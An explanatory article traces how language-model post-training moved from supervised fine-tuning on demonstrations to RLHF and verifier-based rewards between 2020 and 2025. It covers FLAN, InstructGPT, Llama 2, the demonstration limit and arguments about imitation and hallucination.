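# From supervised fine-tuning to RLHF to verifiable rewards: how language-model post-training changed, 2020–2025

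## What is post-training, and what signals can it learn from?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, given everything before it. Tokens are words or fragments of words. Developers train the model in two phases. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next at each point in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the base model into one that answers questions, follows instructions or works through a problem step by step.

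Between 2020 and 2025, developers changed the main training signal they used in this second phase. They first trained models to copy answers written by people, then used people's judgements of the model's answers, and later used programs that check whether an answer is right.

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the term "post-training" to OpenAI and dates its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Earlier authors mostly called the practice fine-tuning. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) uses "post-training" for all the kinds of fine-tuning that follow pretraining.

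Post-training started as a small addition to pretraining. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), post-training the company's InstructGPT models took less than 2% of the computing power and data used for pretraining. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training grows from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The OpenAI figure covers one model's budget, while the SemiAnalysis figures cover two companies' total computing and include projections for the most recent quarters, but together they clearly point to a growing share for post-training.

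### What a base model does with a request

A base model only continues text. Given a request, it produces whatever would plausibly follow that request in its training data, which often isn't an answer.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) tested a base model with 137 billion parameters. When they gave it the sentence "The dog runs." and an instruction to translate it into French, the model continued with "The dog runs after the cat". It scored near zero on most tasks that called for written output when the researchers phrased the task as they would for a person.

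Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Someone who asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get an explanation of gravity, relativity or the Big Bang. Leike said the model guesses at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random webpage. A page with one such request may well list others, so another topic is a reasonable guess at what follows.

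The base model can still translate or explain. Users of GPT-3 learned to write prompts whose most natural continuation was the answer they wanted. To ask whether one sentence follows from another, for instance, they wrote both sentences, added "true, false, or neither?" and ended with "answer:". They could also put a few solved examples before the new one, which is called few-shot prompting. These tricks work, but users have to think about what webpages look like.

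Base models also differ in how well they handle a plain request. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) presents phi-1.5, a base model that could follow simple instructions without any instruction training, though it often failed to stop after answering. Its developers tentatively credit the exercises with answers in the synthetic textbooks used to pretrain it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), researchers gave several openly available base models questions without a conversation template. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, whereas Llama and DeepSeek models did better with a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without one, and the researchers called it a nearly pure base model. So "trained from a base model" can describe quite different starting points, depending on what the pretraining text contained.

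### One problem, three signals

A base model given the maths problem "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left?" might write "22", or it might write the next exercise on the worksheet. A developer who wants it to solve such problems reliably can train it on three kinds of signal.

The oldest method is to have a person write out the solution. If the prompt asks how many rolls are left when 50 are taken from six trays of 12, the person might write, "Six trays of 12 make 72 rolls, and 72 minus 50 is 22, so 22 rolls are left." A prompt paired with a finished answer like this is a demonstration, and training on demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT works much like further pretraining on better-chosen text. At each position, the algorithm raises the probability of the token that the demonstrator wrote next.

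Somebody must be able to produce the whole answer for each demonstration. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to label data, and their set for supervised fine-tuning held about 13,000 prompts. Each demonstration is rich in information because every token in the answer is a target, so if the baker's solution has 30 tokens, the model gets 30 targets.

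Some of those targets matter more than others. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this kind of training doesn't distinguish between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a trivial one, such as the choice between two synonyms. In the baker's problem, "22" is one of 30 targets and counts as much as "rolls".

Alternatively, the person can compare answers from the model instead of writing one. Suppose the model produces two solutions. One arrives at 22 rolls, while the other miscalculates 6 times 12 as 62 and ends up with 12 rolls. The person marks the first as better. The developer must supply a prompt, two answers from a model and someone who can tell which is better. This usually asks less of that person than writing a good answer from scratch, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) says the field took up comparisons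 partly because they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Comparisons also suit tasks like summarization, which have no answer key. One reason to ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten is that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores in early experiments reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019).

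A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, the same as a single yes or no. It doesn't show which step went wrong or whether the chosen answer is any good, since the person would have picked one even if both were wrong. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four answers, which can carry up to two bits. In practice, choices carry less information because judges disagree. In Stiennon and colleagues' summary project, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of a subset of comparisons. People are also slow, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices and use it to score new answers in bulk.

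The last kind of signal comes from a program, here called a verifier, so nobody judges the answers during training. The verifier finds the final number in the model's solution, compares it with 22 and returns right or wrong. This requires a problem with a known answer and an output format the program can read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes both common versions. For maths problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a rule could find it. For programming problems, the developers ran the model's code against a prepared set of tests.

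People still write the problems, answer keys and tests, but they only do so once, and a program can then use them to check any number of attempts. This works better for some tasks than others, because a program can check whether a sum is correct far more easily than whether a eulogy is good.

Each attempt again yields at most one bit about correctness. A solution that reaches 22 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one, and one that goes wrong only in the last subtraction scores no better than gibberish. Many attempts yield less than one bit, depending on how often the model solves the problem. If it succeeds half the time, the result of an attempt carries the full bit. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, the average attempt carries about a hundredth of a bit, because failure was nearly certain.

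A verdict on correctness carries very little information for the length of the text it judges. Each training step for DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero covered 512 attempts, each of which could run to 32,768 tokens in the earlier part of training, and each attempt received a single verdict. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from this arithmetic, which had led its author to find the method's success puzzling. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a widely used post-training library, estimates that each attempt yields roughly one bit and concludes that such training needs to adjust comparatively few parameters. But the number of bits is a poor measure of a signal's value, because most of the 30 targets in the demonstration concern wording, while the verifier's one bit concerns what the developer wanted to know.

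### Learning from the model's own samples

Unlike demonstrations, comparisons and checks apply to text that the model itself produced. Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train on such judgements. The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible answer, and sampling draws one. The reward is the number that a reward model or verifier gives an answer.

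Training then runs in a loop, without anyone showing the model how to solve the problems. Suppose the model produces 16 solutions to the baker's problem, as many as DeepSeek sampled per question. Ten reach the correct answer, 22, and six don't. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions like the ten more probable and solutions like the six less probable. The updated model then produces the next batch of solutions, to this problem or others.

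This changes the text the model learns to continue. Under supervised fine-tuning, it always continues text that a demonstrator began. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, and Stiennon and colleagues list this mismatch among the weaknesses of training on demonstrations. Under reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own solutions, including one that starts with the mistaken 62 rolls. If it then corrects the product, it earns the reward, and training makes such corrections more likely.

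The method also allows a model to find solutions that no demonstrator would have written. DeepSeek's researchers trained R1-Zero without first using supervised fine-tuning because they hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model tries.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy already produces occasionally. If all 16 solutions sampled for a problem are wrong, none scores higher than the others, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. For this reason, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* measured how often base models found a right answer within eight samples before judging them ready for this kind of training.

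The same signal can be used with different training methods. A developer can use a program to check sampled solutions, then discard the wrong ones and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the rest, as several groups did before 2024. *Direct Preference Optimization* introduced a way to train on comparisons without reinforcement learning. The field's two best-known abbreviations each name both a signal and a method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from a model of human preferences, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes it from a verifier.

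### Six dates, and the order of invention

Six projects show how post-training changed. The training signal is partly unknown for one of them, OpenAI's o1 model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve o1's chain of thought (the reasoning text the model writes before its answer), but does not explain where the reward came from.

| Date | Project | Reported by | What the model learned from |
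|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | RLHF for summaries | Stiennon and colleagues | Comparisons of summaries, after supervised fine-tuning |
| September 2021 | FLAN | Wei and colleagues | Demonstrations: existing datasets rephrased as instructions |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT | Ouyang and colleagues | Demonstrations, then comparisons |
| September 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its chain of thought; source of reward not stated |
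| November 2024 | Tülu 3 | Lambert and colleagues | Demonstrations, then comparisons, then checked answers |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | *DeepSeek-R1* | Mainly checked answers, with demonstrations and preference scores in supporting roles |

The table's first two rows put preferences before demonstrations, the reverse of what some readers may expect. RLHF on language models is older than the table suggests. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 in September 2019, two years before FLAN, and researchers had used the technique on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. Rewards computed by a program have an even longer history in language research. From 2015 on, researchers used reinforcement learning to raise a translation's or summary's score on BLEU or ROUGE, formulas that count the overlap with a text written by a person. Unlike a check on whether 22 is the right number, these formulas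 measure resemblance to a reference, so a fluent mistranslation can still score well. Lambert and Timbers (2026) note in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that the name RLVR first appeared with Tülu 3.

The three stages therefore refer to the methods that dominated at a given time, and methods came into wide use well after they were invented. When OpenAI released its first InstructGPT models to customers in January 2021, it had trained them only on demonstrations, even though its researchers had already published two papers on RLHF for language models.

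## Why did demonstrations come first?

Training on demonstrations required almost nothing new. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same algorithm as pretraining, and by 2020 researchers had already published many questions paired with answers. Demonstrations were also a practical way to get a model whose answers were good enough to be worth comparing in RLHF.

### What supervised fine-tuning rewards

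Take a prompt x and a demonstrated answer made of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ. The algorithm tries to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and each p is the probability the model gives the demonstrator's next token, given the prompt and the demonstrator's answer so far. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training mostly changes the model where it gave the demonstrator's choice a low probability.

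Developers often leave the prompt out of the training loss. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, for example, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained their model T0 to produce the answer, not the prompt.

The probabilities at each position add up to one, so raising the probability of the demonstrator's token lowers those of the alternatives, including correct ones. Suppose seven in ten demonstrators start their solution to the baker's problem with "Six" and the other three start with "The". The loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Minimizing the loss therefore makes the model match its demonstrators' habits, good and bad. No term in the formula depends on whether the answer is right or useful, so the developer has to rely on the demonstrators for that.

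### Why GPT-3 needed examples in its prompt

Before GPT-3, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model separately for each task, on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3 as a way to avoid this. They tested the model without further training, giving it either an instruction alone (zero-shot) or, typically, 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt (few-shot). They did not fine-tune GPT-3, but called doing so a promising direction for future work.

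The examples made a large difference on some tests and a small one on others:

| Test of GPT-3 | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| French to English translation (BLEU score) | 21.2 | 39.2 |

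A few dozen examples can't teach a model French or the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so GPT-3 must already have had most of the ability it seemed to lack without them. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of the expected answers, were unlike the text GPT-3 had trained on. The clearest case is LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage alone indicates that the model should stop after one word, so GPT-3 also gave probability to longer continuations. Examples in a fill-in-the-blank format made the task clear.

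### Turning old datasets into instructions

Wei and colleagues at Google similarly suggested that GPT-3 scored poorly in zero-shot tests because a prompt without examples may look too unlike pretraining text. To address this, they fine-tuned a model on tasks phrased as instructions, a method now called instruction tuning. Creating many tasks from scratch would have been expensive, so they rephrased existing public datasets. In a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, for example, a single sentence asking for the review's sentiment turns every entry into a demonstration. The team wrote ten such templates for each of 62 datasets, so about 620 short texts were enough to convert the whole collection.

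Five months earlier, *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) had used an even more direct source of instructions, the guidelines researchers write for the online workers they pay to build datasets. Mishra's team collected guidelines from the creators of nine datasets and divided them into 61 small tasks, a collection they named Natural Instructions. They then fine-tuned BART, a model with only 140 million parameters. On tasks it had not trained on, it did 19% better with instructions than without them. Adding more training tasks helped only the model that received instructions.

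Wei and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, tuning their 137-billion-parameter base model to produce FLAN. Up to three of the ten templates for each dataset reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. Tuning took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores and used less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether FLAN could follow instructions for kinds of task it hadn't been trained on. The paper sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation or reading comprehension, and trained a separate model for each cluster it tested, leaving that whole cluster out of the training data. When it tested whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another, it also left out the paraphrase datasets because they were too similar to that task.

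FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 it also beat GPT-3 when GPT-3 was given examples in the prompt. For these counts the researchers used whichever template had scored best on a separate development set, so a user's first attempt at an instruction might do worse. GPT-3's published scores probably had a similar advantage. When Sanh and colleagues tried ten prompts on one of the datasets, GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the published wording, below the published 63.5%, and close to chance with the other nine.

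To find out what produced the gains, Wei and colleagues held out three task clusters and added the other seven to the training data one at a time. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and it hadn't levelled off by the seventh. They also trained models on the same tasks with the instructions either removed, leaving only inputs and outputs, or replaced by the dataset's name. Both versions did substantially worse on unseen tasks. The gains therefore depended on describing the tasks in words as well as on training on many of them.

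Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already resembled pretraining. On seven tests of commonsense and pronoun resolution, many of which ask the model to finish a sentence or paragraph, FLAN beat its base model on only three. Instructions in the prompt could even lower scores. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a story, T0 scored 33.65% with instructions and 57.93% when Sanh and colleagues removed them. Both results fit the idea that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to recognize what it is being asked to do, which doesn't help when the task is just to continue the text.

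### Did small models benefit too?

Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning helped their models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on unseen tasks but harmed those with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's entire capacity, leaving none for new tasks.

T0, released a month after FLAN, didn't fit this explanation. It had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from task types held out of T0's training. A version with 3 billion parameters also improved. Sanh and colleagues point to two differences from FLAN that might explain this. T0 was built on T5, a model pretrained to fill in gaps in text before it learned to continue text. T0's prompts were also more varied, because 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote them and were encouraged to be creative.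 One prompt is written in the voice of a Quora administrator asking whether two posts are the same question and can be merged.

By late 2022, Google had expanded its training data to 1,836 tasks and used it to tune PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, into Flan-PaLM. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tested the same data on five sizes of the much smaller T5, using between 8 tasks and the full set. Performance on unseen tasks kept rising up to the full set for every size except the smallest. So FLAN's harm to small models was not a general rule. It may still apply to some models pretrained only to predict the next token, because the counterexamples, T0 and the tuned T5 models, all shared T5's different pretraining.

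Longpre and colleagues also found that the make-up of the training data strongly affected performance. Including solved examples in as few as 5% of the training prompts improved the model's results even on prompts without any. Removing the reversed tasks cut a 3-billion-parameter model's zero-shot score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, from 50.3% to 41.7%. With the full mixture, that model slightly outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that other researchers had tuned on about 2,000 tasks, though the two started from different base models.

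### OpenAI's demonstrations

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model for OpenAI's customers but had no existing record of what those customers would ask. People using the base GPT-3 model seldom typed plain instructions. The team therefore asked contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, to write prompts as well as answers. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the training set (89%), and customers supplied the rest.

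Some of the contractors' prompts were tasks they invented, some combined an instruction with several solved examples, and others were based on uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's service. The researchers often made several training items from one instruction by pairing it with different examples, so the set contained fewer distinct instructions than training items. Most answers were short, with median lengths of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

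This small dataset made the later stages possible. Customers typed instructions into an OpenAI model trained on demonstrations, and those prompts became most of the material for preference training. Most of the answers that contractors compared also came from models trained on demonstrations. People can compare answers from a base model, but choosing between two texts that both ignore the request gives the model little guidance. The demonstration stage took little computing, even compared with the rest of post-training. For the largest model it used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a quadrillion operations per second), against 60 for the reinforcement learning stage.

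The team trained the model for 16 epochs, or passes through the full set of demonstrations. After the first epoch, the loss on demonstrations held out for validation began to rise. This is normally a sign of overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones, and a reason to stop training. But people's ratings of the model's answers kept improving with more epochs.

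Validation loss depends on how probable the model finds the exact words of a demonstrator's answer to a new prompt, but a person rating an answer doesn't care whether it uses those words. A model can therefore become worse at predicting the demonstrator's phrasing while becoming better at answering. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues chose their final supervised models, which had learned from demonstrations, by the score of a reward model trained on human comparisons. They found that this score predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

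### Whose instructions does the data represent?

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the public datasets could have done the same job. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on FLAN's data and on T0's. Each version they selected was trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of prompts in OpenAI's supervised set. Contractors judged the models' answers to customers' prompts.

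Both models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt. Both did worse than the model trained only on OpenAI's demonstrations. The paper calls the difference slight, but the judges preferred the FLAN model's answer to the demonstration-trained model's only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's only 26.8% of the time. (InstructGPT itself, which had preference training as well, won 73.4% of its comparisons with the same baseline.)

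The researchers' main explanation is that public datasets contain the wrong mix of tasks. Academics prefer tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of use, according to the contractors who categorized customers' prompts. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%, with requests such as a short story about a bear at the beach or five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. The second explanation is that the inputs in public datasets lack variety, at least of the kind that real users care about.

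This test used prompts from OpenAI's customers and judgements from its contractors. On academic tasks, the result was reversed. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) expanded the earlier collection of 61 tasks to 1,616, with contributions from 88 language-processing practitioners and students. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on part of the collection and compared it with the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT on 119 English tasks unseen by their model. The smaller model won by 9.9 points on ROUGE-L, a version of the ROUGE overlap score. ROUGE-L penalizes correct answers worded differently from the reference, so it suited the academic model, much as the customers' prompts and contractors' judgements suited OpenAI's.

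Each model did best on requests like those in its training data, so how well a model "follows instructions" depends partly on who gives them. Researchers wrote the instructions behind FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions. OpenAI's data was closer to commercial use, but it also came from a narrow group. The company's contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. They followed guidelines written by OpenAI's researchers, who also settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. For most of the project, OpenAI selected customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the selection towards the company's own networks. More than 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that neither the contractors nor the customers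 represent everyone who uses language models or is affected by them.

OpenAI did not publish the dataset. As Wang and colleagues complained in 2022, this left outside researchers unable to tell how much of InstructGPT's success came from its supervised data. For their own experiments, these researchers could use the public collections, which people in their field had written.

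## What can a model not learn by imitating demonstrations?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the demonstrator's text, even if a developer hires better demonstrators or collects instructions closer to what users ask. Several researchers argued that this objective itself limits a model. Their arguments, some stronger than others, helped move developers towards training on judgements.

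### Three objections from 2020

Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons why imitating people's summaries might not produce good summaries. The first was that the loss treats serious and trivial errors alike. This would do no harm if a model matched its demonstrators perfectly, because it would then get facts right as often as they do. Real models fall short of a perfect match, so training favours whatever lowers the loss most. In the 30-token solution to the baker's problem, raising the probability of "22" from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by about 0.6, while raising the probability of each of the other 29 tokens from 0.80 to 0.85 lowers it by about 1.8. Slightly better wording therefore lowers the loss about three times as much as a large improvement in the answer.

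They also objected that the model has to put probability on every demonstration, including the careless ones. Developers can reduce this problem by removing careless answers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 answers from the Stack Exchange forums, once with filters for quality and style and once without. Filtering raised the model's helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale, as graded by ChatGPT. But filtering requires judging which answers are good, so the developer is no longer relying on demonstrations alone.

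The remaining objection was that errors can compound once the model has to continue its own text instead of a demonstrator's. If each token carried a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, a 30-token answer would have no such mistakes 74% of the time, and a 300-token answer only 5% of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic, since models do correct themselves, but it shows why Stiennon and colleagues expected their method to matter most for long texts. Researchers are still working on the problem. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that on-policy distillation, in which the model writes the text itself and a teacher corrects it, is the better method when the expert's feedback is noisy.

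Stiennon and colleagues also expected judgements to scale better than demonstrations to tasks where a good demonstration takes great skill or a long time. They couldn't test this because, after spending thousands of hours of paid work on collecting comparisons, they didn't gather an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, due to the cost. Their supervised model learned from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, so some of its weaknesses may have come from those summaries rather than from imitation itself.

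### Why Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations

Three years later, Meta reached a similar view through practice. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that many on the team initially preferred demonstrations because they carry a denser signal. The team began with public instruction datasets but found that many lacked the variety and quality needed for dialogue. They set aside millions of those examples, used a few thousand better ones from paid annotators, and got notably better results. They stopped collecting after 27,540 examples.

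Meta's team compared 180 of the annotators' answers by hand with answers from the fine-tuned model and found that the model's were often as good. Paying for more answers of that standard made little sense, so Meta shifted its annotators towards comparing answers and eventually collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the people who write the demonstrations. Even good annotators vary a great deal, and the model learns to imitate all their work, including the worst. They write that its performance is also "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". People can still judge writing that is better than their own.

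Meta's team explained its decision but didn't measure the limit on what a model can learn from demonstrations. It didn't report what another 27,000 demonstrations, or more skilled writers, would have added. It also found that data from different annotation vendors produced models of markedly different quality, which suggests that choosing demonstrators well could still have helped.

### The demonstration limit

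The cap follows from a short calculation, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, set out in general form. Suppose there are k demonstrators, and fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that demonstrator i gives answer y to prompt x. If each of them is equally likely to supply the training answer, the answers follow the average of their distributions:

f̄(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)] / k

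Minimizing the loss makes the model match this average. Let r(x, y) be any score for the quality of an answer. The model's expected score is the average of the demonstrators' expected scores, and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. A model that has learned perfectly from its demonstrators therefore can't have a higher expected score than the best of them, a bound called the demonstration limit, as long as its answers are drawn with the probabilities it learned.

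If anything, Meta's wording overstates what a model can learn by imitation. If one annotator is right 80% of the time and another 40%, a model that imitates both equally will be right 60% of the time. To reach 80%, the developer has to know which annotator is better and drop the other's demonstrations.

The proof also assumes that the demonstrators all answer the same mix of prompts and that the model has unlimited data. Real demonstrations don't meet these conditions, and developers rarely sample from the model's unchanged probabilities. Each of these differences gives the model a way to do better than the people it learned from.

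### How a model can beat its demonstrators

The simplest way is to take a majority vote over several samples. Suppose demonstrators answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, so each sample from the model is also right 60% of the time. With three independent samples, the majority is right whenever at least two of them are, which has probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 64.8% without any new training, and with five samples accuracy reaches 68.3%.

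Majority voting over a model's samples helps only if the demonstrators' errors are independent. Suppose all the demonstrators know the answers to the same 60% of questions and share the same misconceptions about the rest. The model then repeats each misconception in every sample, and the majority answer is right 60% of the time, no matter how many samples are drawn.

Lowering a sampling setting called temperature has much the same effect as a vote. To sample at temperature τ, a program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, a split of 60% to 40% becomes roughly 69% to 31%, and near zero the model almost always gives the more common answer.

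Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, where ratings measure players' skill. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and two others had limits of 1,300 and 1,500. The models received no representation of the board and no list of the rules. In test games against the chess program Stockfish, a model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

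At a temperature close to zero, the first two models played at a rating of about 1,500, well above any player in their training data. As the theory predicts, they surpassed those players only at low temperatures. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the model with the 1,000 cut-off, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder, but if different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common one.

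The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is something like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't account for the gap between 1,500 and 2,000. In support, they found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating cut-offs. They also caution that a model's ability to cancel out players' errors is not evidence that it could find solutions beyond human experts.

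The same benefit is harder to get in ordinary writing. A low temperature favours the most common next token, which may not lead to the most common final answer, let alone the best one. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures helped several language models on SQuAD, a reading test with short answers. The evidence from summaries is mixed. Stiennon and colleagues found that a T5 model fine-tuned on news summaries and sampled at a low temperature wrote better summaries than those in its training data, though it copied heavily from the articles. Their own supervised model, trained on Reddit summaries and sampled at temperature zero, earned the top mark for 20% of its summaries, compared with 23% for summaries written by Reddit users.

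A model can also gain from demonstrators who know different things. If a chemist answers the chemistry questions and a lawyer answers the legal ones, a model that learns from both can do better across the whole set than either of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection and distinguishes it from skill denoising, in which the demonstrators' errors cancel out. It also describes skill generalization, in which a model combines what it learned from several experts to answer questions that none of them could. In the paper's experiments with simulated experts, several kinds of diversity in the training data helped models surpass their sources. So a large and varied group of demonstrators can take a model further than Meta's remark about the most skilled annotators suggests, but the developer still needs people who get the hard parts right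 reasonably often.

### Do demonstrations teach a model to make things up?

In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made a different argument, which applies even when every demonstration is correct. He pictured a model's knowledge as a network of facts from pretraining, and fine-tuning as learning how to use that network. Suppose a demonstration pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the network already contains that fact, the model learns to state it. Suppose another demonstration gives *Solo* as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the network doesn't contain that fact. According to Schulman, the model then learns to answer confidently even when it lacks the answer. Training on wrong answers can also teach a model to withhold facts it learned in pretraining.

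The loss makes the problem worse because it produces the largest updates on facts the model didn't know. The people who write demonstrations can't avoid this because they don't know which facts the model already knows.

Leo Gao had made a similar argument two years earlier in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, and it applies to skills as well as facts. Gao's example is a person who is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator. A model that imitates this person will use the calculator just as rarely, even if its arithmetic is much worse.

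A model can learn to produce answers that admit uncertainty if demonstrators write some, but Schulman argued that it won't learn when to produce them, because that depends on the model's knowledge, not the demonstrator's. A reward, however, can depend on the model's knowledge. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1. Guessing then has a positive expected score only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right, so reinforcement learning favours answering above that level of confidence and abstaining below it.

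Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sets out the argument at length and calls it provable, but gives no experiment. The argument has two weak points. First, training changes the model's parameters, so the model might learn that the film is called *Solo* instead of learning to guess. Goldberg accepts this but replies that memorizing single answers does little good, because developers want behaviour that carries over to new questions. Experiments are needed to show whether guessing is the habit that carries over. Second, reinforcement learning can reward "I don't know" only if the model sometimes says it, so Goldberg suggests starting with some demonstrations of abstaining.

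One reader replied to Goldberg with results from InstructGPT, where models trained only on demonstrations made things up less often than both the base models and the models with preference training. These results are not strong evidence against Schulman's argument, because OpenAI measured this on tasks such as summarization, where the model should use only the text in the prompt. Schulman's argument is about questions the model has to answer from memory, and Goldberg explicitly limits it to those.

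Schulman presented preference training as only a partial fix. People comparing two answers may not have the information to check them, and a reward model that only ranks answers doesn't clearly measure how wrong the worse one is. His argument is a good reason to train a model on its own answers, but it doesn't establish that human preferences are the right way to score them.

### How much do demonstrations need to teach?

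Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. The objections so far instead treat demonstrations as the source of a model's ability. If the hypothesis is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough, and the demonstrators' own knowledge should matter less than the demonstration limit suggests. For example, a model could learn how to lay out a helpful reply from a few cookery answers, then write one about chemistry using what it learned in pretraining.

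To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on just 1,000 examples, without any preference training. They took 750 from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. Crowd workers then compared the result, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts:

| LIMA compared with | LIMA's answer equal or preferred |
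|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

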